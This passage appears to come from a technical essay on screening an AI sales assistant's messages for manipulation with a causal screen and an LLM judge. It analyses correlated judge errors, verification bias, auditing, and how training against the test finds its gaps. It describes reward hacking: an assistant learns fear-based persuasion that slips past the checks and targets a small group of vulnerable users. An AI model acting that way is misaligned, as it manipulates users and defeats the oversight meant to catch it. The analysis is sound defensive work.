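Researchers have long studied classifiers that may decline to decide, under names such as "selective classification" and "classification with a reject option". In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) analyse a version with two thresholds. A program scores each case, decides those with high or low scores and sends the rest to a person. Muric and Minton assume the person is always right. If p is the probability that a case is positive, review then prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so it is most valuable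 at p = 0.5.

Assuming that the reviewer makes no errors would make a hybrid test look much better than it is. In the insurance example, the calculation would include only the screen's 145 errors and omit the other 488.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop this assumption. In their method, called learning to defer, a model learns when to pass a case to a decision-maker who may be inconsistent or biased. They give the example of a program that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. It seems natural for the program to pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the program should decide after all. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule is:

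```
gain from passing a case on = screen's chance of error − judge's chance of error
```

If 10% of messages of a certain kind are manipulative, a screen that clears them all misclassifies 10% of them. If the judge would misclassify 16%, sending them to the judge makes the test less accurate, even though the screen can't determine which ones are manipulative. A developer choosing which cases to send therefore needs to know both which ones the causal graph can't settle and how accurate the judge is on them.

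*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) distinguishes declining to decide a case because it is ambiguous from declining because it is novel. A causal screen can handle ambiguous cases by sending the judge every message that might work through fear, but it may miss novel ones. If the graph has no arrow for a new kind of influence, the screen finds no path from that influence to the reward and may clear the message. A developer could add a separate rule that sends unfamiliar kinds of message to the judge, whatever the graph implies.

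### Shared blind spots

When a screen only blocks clear wrongs, a manipulative message gets through only if both the screen and the judge miss it. If the screen misses 20% of manipulative messages and the judge misses 30%, then 6% would get through if the judge did as well on the messages that the screen misses as on the others. But subtle messages are probably harder for both to catch, which would raise the share above 6%.

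Suppose that 800 of 1,000 manipulative messages are blatant and 200 are subtle, and that within each group the screen's errors are independent of the judge's.

| | Messages | Screen misses | Judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 800 | 40 (5%) | 160 (20%) | 8 (1%) |
| Subtle | 200 | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 112 (56%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) | 120 (12%) |

The screen and the judge still miss 20% and 30% overall, but 12% of messages get past both, twice as many as the multiplication predicts. The judge misses 120 of the 200 messages that the screen lets through, or 60%. Statisticians call this conditional dependence, meaning that the two results are related even among cases with the same true status. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the usual correction, which adds a covariance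 term:

```
both miss = (screen's miss rate × judge's miss rate) + covariance
   12%    =              (20% × 30%)                 +    6%
```

This covariance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33. In the worst case, the judge would also miss every message that the screen missed, and 20% would get through. The screen still helps in this example, because the judge alone would miss 30%, but it helps less than a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect.

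Fanshawe and colleagues show the same effect in patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. If the tests were independent, acting on any positive result should have detected 99%, but the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the detection rate stayed at 90%. With only 10 cancers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The figures for the 1,299 patients without cancer are firmer. If the tests were independent, 18.9% of these patients would have had at least one false alarm, but only 13.6% did, because the same people tended to test positive both times. Similarly, if either stage can block a message, fewer messages are wrongly blocked when the stages' mistakes overlap.

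Overlap also does less damage when the screen is used only to exempt cases it judges innocent. A manipulative message then gets through if the screen exempts it or the judge misses it. With error rates of 20% and 30%, 44% of manipulative messages would get through if the errors were independent, compared with 38% given the overlap in the table. Tuberculosis screening has the same structure when a patient needs both symptoms and a positive smear to count as detected. In surveys cited in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025), 42% of people with the disease had symptoms and 41% had a positive smear. If the two were independent, 17% would have had both, but the surveys found 22%. Even with overlap, a screen that only exempts cases can't let through fewer manipulative messages than the judge would alone.

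How much the errors of a screen and a judge overlap depends on how the screen works. A program that compares sales with a log of clicks has little in common with a judge who reads the conversation. But if one language model fills in the nodes of the graph and another acts as the judge, they may well miss the same cases.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges of different designs make different mistakes. They compared ordinary language models, which reason before answering, with cheap models that return only probabilities, on material that included student essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. On 84 of the most confident errors by one cheap model, Jev, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, versus the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second cheap model, the figures were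 86.5% and 47.9%.

They then simulated a two-stage test in which Jev, the cheap model, kept its confident verdicts and a language model decided the rest. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, putting Jev first gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge when the second stage was one of these three models. The small gain fits the condition derived above, that a first stage can improve accuracy only through cases that it gets right and the second stage would get wrong. Some of the shared errors may reflect disagreement among people, since among items with several human ratings, most of Jev's confident errors were on those that had divided the raters. On most of the nine test sets, though, a two-stage test matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

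Using a second judge from another company may not stop the two judges from making the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers with known preferences. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Error correlations between leading models from different companies averaged 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found higher correlations between models from the same developer.

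A judge that makes different errors from the others is useful only if it is also accurate enough. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models were much less accurate. On this test, a majority vote of the three leading models scored 93.3%, while a mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5%.

### Accuracy on the remaining cases

A developer usually has one accuracy figure for a judge, from a test on a broad sample of messages. Using that figure in the formulas can reverse the comparison between the hybrid test and the judge alone. In the 10,000-message example, the judge misses 15% of all manipulative messages and blocks 5% of all legitimate ones. With those rates, the formulas give:

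```
false clearance rate = 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.175
wrongful block rate  = 0.01 + 0.29 × 0.05 = 0.0245
```

The hybrid test makes 83 more errors than the 550 that the judge would make alone, although this calculation predicts only about 320 in total. The prediction is too low because the broad sample consisted mostly of easy cases, which the screen removes before they reach the judge.

Medical researchers call this kind of variation between groups the spectrum effect, which Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) describe in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Kendall and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical tongue swab for tuberculosis, based on data from real studies. The swab would detect 33% of cases in the general population, 55% among people with a cough and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms, because people with worse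 symptoms tend to carry more bacteria. Selecting people by their symptoms therefore leaves cases that are easier for the test to detect, whereas a causal screen leaves the judge with harder ones.

Kendall and colleagues argue that a test is really characterised by which cases it can detect. The percentage it detects also depends on who takes it. A developer can therefore record the judge's accuracy separately for different kinds of message. In the table, the judge misses 20% of blatant messages and 70% of subtle ones. If the screen passes on 40 blatant and 160 subtle messages, the developer can predict that the judge will miss 8 + 112 = 120 of the 200. The judge's overall miss rate of 30% would predict only 60. The prediction can still fail if the screen tends to pass on the hardest messages within each group, so the developer still needs to test the judge on the messages that the screen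 passes on.

The mix of cases that reach the judge also changes whenever someone changes the screen. If a developer adds a rule that catches invented deadlines, the judge's miss rate may rise even though the judge is no worse, because the screen now removes some cases the judge used to catch easily.

### Errors that leave no record

Suppose the company reviews only the cases the judge decides. Its statistics then include the judge's mistakes but omit the screen's 50 false clearances and 95 wrongful blocks, so the company may keep improving the judge while the screen goes on making the same errors.

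Prostate cancer testing has this problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test result exceeds a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only positive results makes a test seem better at finding disease than it is and worse at recognising healthy people.

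The hybrid test would show the same pattern if an expert panel checked every message that the screen blocked or passed on, but none that it cleared. The panel would find 450 manipulative messages, 75 of which had got through.

| | According to the panel | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages that get through | 75 of 450 (17%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Legitimate messages that the test blocks | 508 of 2,850 (18%) | 508 of 9,500 (5%) |

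The company would think its test was stricter than it is, and might relax the test when it should tighten it. Complaints could also push the company to relax the test, because a user whose correction to a sales record fails will probably notice, while most of the shoppers in the e-book experiment did not notice that the chatbot was steering them.

The gap can also persist through retraining. If the developer retrains both stages on last year's judged messages, the training data will contain none of the messages the old screen wrongly cleared.

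### When the assistant trains against the test

The error rates so far apply to a fixed set of messages. If a company rewards an assistant for sales and gives it nothing for blocked messages, training will change which messages the assistant sends. The average error rate on the old messages is then a poor guide to the rate on the new ones.

In the earlier example, 20% of users bought insurance after a bare quote and 35% after a frightening story. Telling the story therefore sells more insurance as long as more than 20/35, or about 57%, of attempts get through. If a test blocked 40% of frightening stories, the assistant would still sell slightly more by telling them, to 0.60 × 0.35 = 21% of users instead of 20%.

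A stricter test may not help if its errors are uneven. Suppose it blocks 99 versions of the story every time but always allows the hundredth. Its average accuracy is high, but an assistant that finds the hundredth version in training earns 0.35 with it, and training won't push it back to the quote. A penalty for blocked messages doesn't affect a version that both stages always allow. Under training, the largest gap that raises reward therefore matters more than the test's average accuracy.

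Williams and colleagues found that the gap can also be a small group of people. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rated harmful replies highly. The assistant learned to recognise these users from the context and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but treated nearly everyone else properly. An average over all users would barely show this.

Adding judges reduces the problem but does not remove it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when a system generates K candidate answers and picks the one with the highest average score from J judges. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the errors all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is:

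```
v = σ² × ( 1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ )
```

With ρ = 0.5, one judge gives σ², three judges give 0.67σ², and no number of judges gets below 0.5σ². What remains is the error that the judges share. Apart from any constant bias, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

```
√( 2 × v × ln K )
```

With very many judges and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 2.1σ for the best of 100 candidates and 3.0σ for the best of 10,000. This slow growth is mildly reassuring, but the result holds only if very large errors are no more common than under a bell curve and stay that way as the system adapts to earlier scores. A manipulative style that impresses every judge could violate both conditions.

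Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone aren't enough to detect a shared error. If all the judges overrated a warm tone by two points, their scores would be the same as if warm messages really were two points better. The error wouldn't make the judges disagree, so a developer who looked for disagreement as a warning sign would miss it.

Experimental results are consistent with this picture. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined verdict of several evaluators at first got better at maths problems, but with further training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models, which score answers during training, resisted this better than single ones. Groups whose members had differed since their initial training did better than groups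 whose members differed only in the final stage, though some tricks still worked on every member.

Training can find a way around a screen that only blocks messages. A causal restriction on the training objective instead changes what training rewards. A path-specific objective, for example, gives no credit for sales that come through fear, so a frightening message that gets past the judge receives no extra reward. But training still favours any profitable path that the objective leaves open, such as misleading the approver under MONA. Before release, the developer could train a test copy of the assistant against both stages and have people examine what it learned to do.

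### Which mistakes a later stage can correct

The four arrangements described at the start differ in what happens after a mistake.

| Arrangement | Mistakes that a later stage can still correct | Mistakes that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Screen blocks clear wrongs | The screen overlooks a manipulative message, and the judge catches it | The screen blocks a legitimate message |
| Screen exempts clearly innocent cases | The screen doesn't exempt a legitimate message, and the judge allows it | The screen exempts a manipulative message |
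| People label paths in advance | None, unless a judge also reviews cases | Somebody labels a path wrongly |
| Causal restriction shapes training | The assistant writes a bad message, and a separate check stops it | The assistant learns from mistaken approval or from a path that the graph omits |

If the judge's verdicts stay the same, a screen that only blocks can't add false clearances, and a screen that only exempts can't add wrongful blocks. A company that mainly fears manipulation should therefore prefer a screen that only blocks, although it saves less labour when most messages are innocent. The company can also let users appeal when the screen blocks their messages or requests, whereas nobody is likely to appeal against a false clearance.

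A wrong label on a path affects more messages than a wrong verdict on a single message, because the label applies to every message that takes the path. Suppose people label 20 paths, each carrying 500 of the 10,000 messages, and each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average, 200 messages will get the wrong treatment. A judge who errs independently on 2% of messages will also average 200 errors, and will nearly always make between 170 and 230. With the labels, there is a 67% chance of no errors and a 33% chance that at least 500 messages get the wrong treatment.

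The arrangement may have no later judge to repair the errors that a wrong label causes. Even if it has one, the company may have told the judge to accept the labels as settled. However, correcting one label fixes all 500 cases from then on.

Corrections take longer in the arrangement that relies on training. If a reviewer has approved frightening messages for months, better instructions to the reviewer won't change the assistant until the company trains it again. Checking finished messages can limit the harm in the meantime, if the people who check them don't make the same mistake as the reviewer.

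### Auditing the screen and the judge

To find out what the screen misses, the company has to examine a random sample of the messages the screen cleared, because a search for suspicious messages would find only the kinds of manipulation that somebody already suspects. A different judge should audit the sample, since the same one might repeat the screen's mistakes.

The main difficulty is that the errors are rare. In the example, 50 of the 6,700 cleared messages are manipulative. A random sample of 300 would contain about two on average and has a 10% chance of containing none. Finding none would not show that the screen is safe, because up to about 65 of the 6,700 could still be manipulative at the usual 95% confidence level. That is more than the 62 errors the judge would make on all the cases the screen decides.

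Each manipulative message in the sample stands for about 22 in the full set, so the estimate is 0, 22 or 45 if the auditors find none, one or two. This is why statistical corrections can't make up for a lack of known misses, as stated in the title of *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*. The company needs a larger sample, or it can combine several months of audits if neither the screen nor the assistant has changed.

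Blocked messages take much less work to audit. Of the 295 that the screen blocks, 95 are legitimate, so a random sample of 50 would probably contain about 16 wrongful blocks, enough to show that the blocking rule is doing badly.

Random sampling can miss most of the harm when it falls on a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable in the way Williams and colleagues simulated, a random sample of 300 conversations would include only about six with such users. The company can draw an extra sample from users who seem unusually dependent on the assistant, or from conversations that led to unusually expensive purchases. It should report these results separately or weight them by the size of each group, because mixing them with the random sample would distort the overall rate.

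Auditors also make mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that with only one measure of quality, its random errors look exactly like an error that all the judges share. They recommend two measures whose errors are independent, preferably ones that work in different ways. For example, an insurance company could compare an expert panel's verdicts with records of cancelled policies and rejected claims. Both are imperfect guides to manipulation, but the panel's preferences in writing style are unlikely to affect whether a claim is rejected.

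To test the judge, the company should sample only from cases that the screen passes on, and report missed manipulation and wrongful blocks separately. This also requires a large sample, because only 8% of the remaining cases in the example are manipulative. A random sample of 300 would include about 25 manipulative messages. If the judge missed 30% of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 48%. A sample of 1,200 would include about 100 and narrow the range to roughly 21% to 39%. The company would have to repeat the test after any change to the screen, the judge or the assistant's training, since each can change which cases are left to judge.
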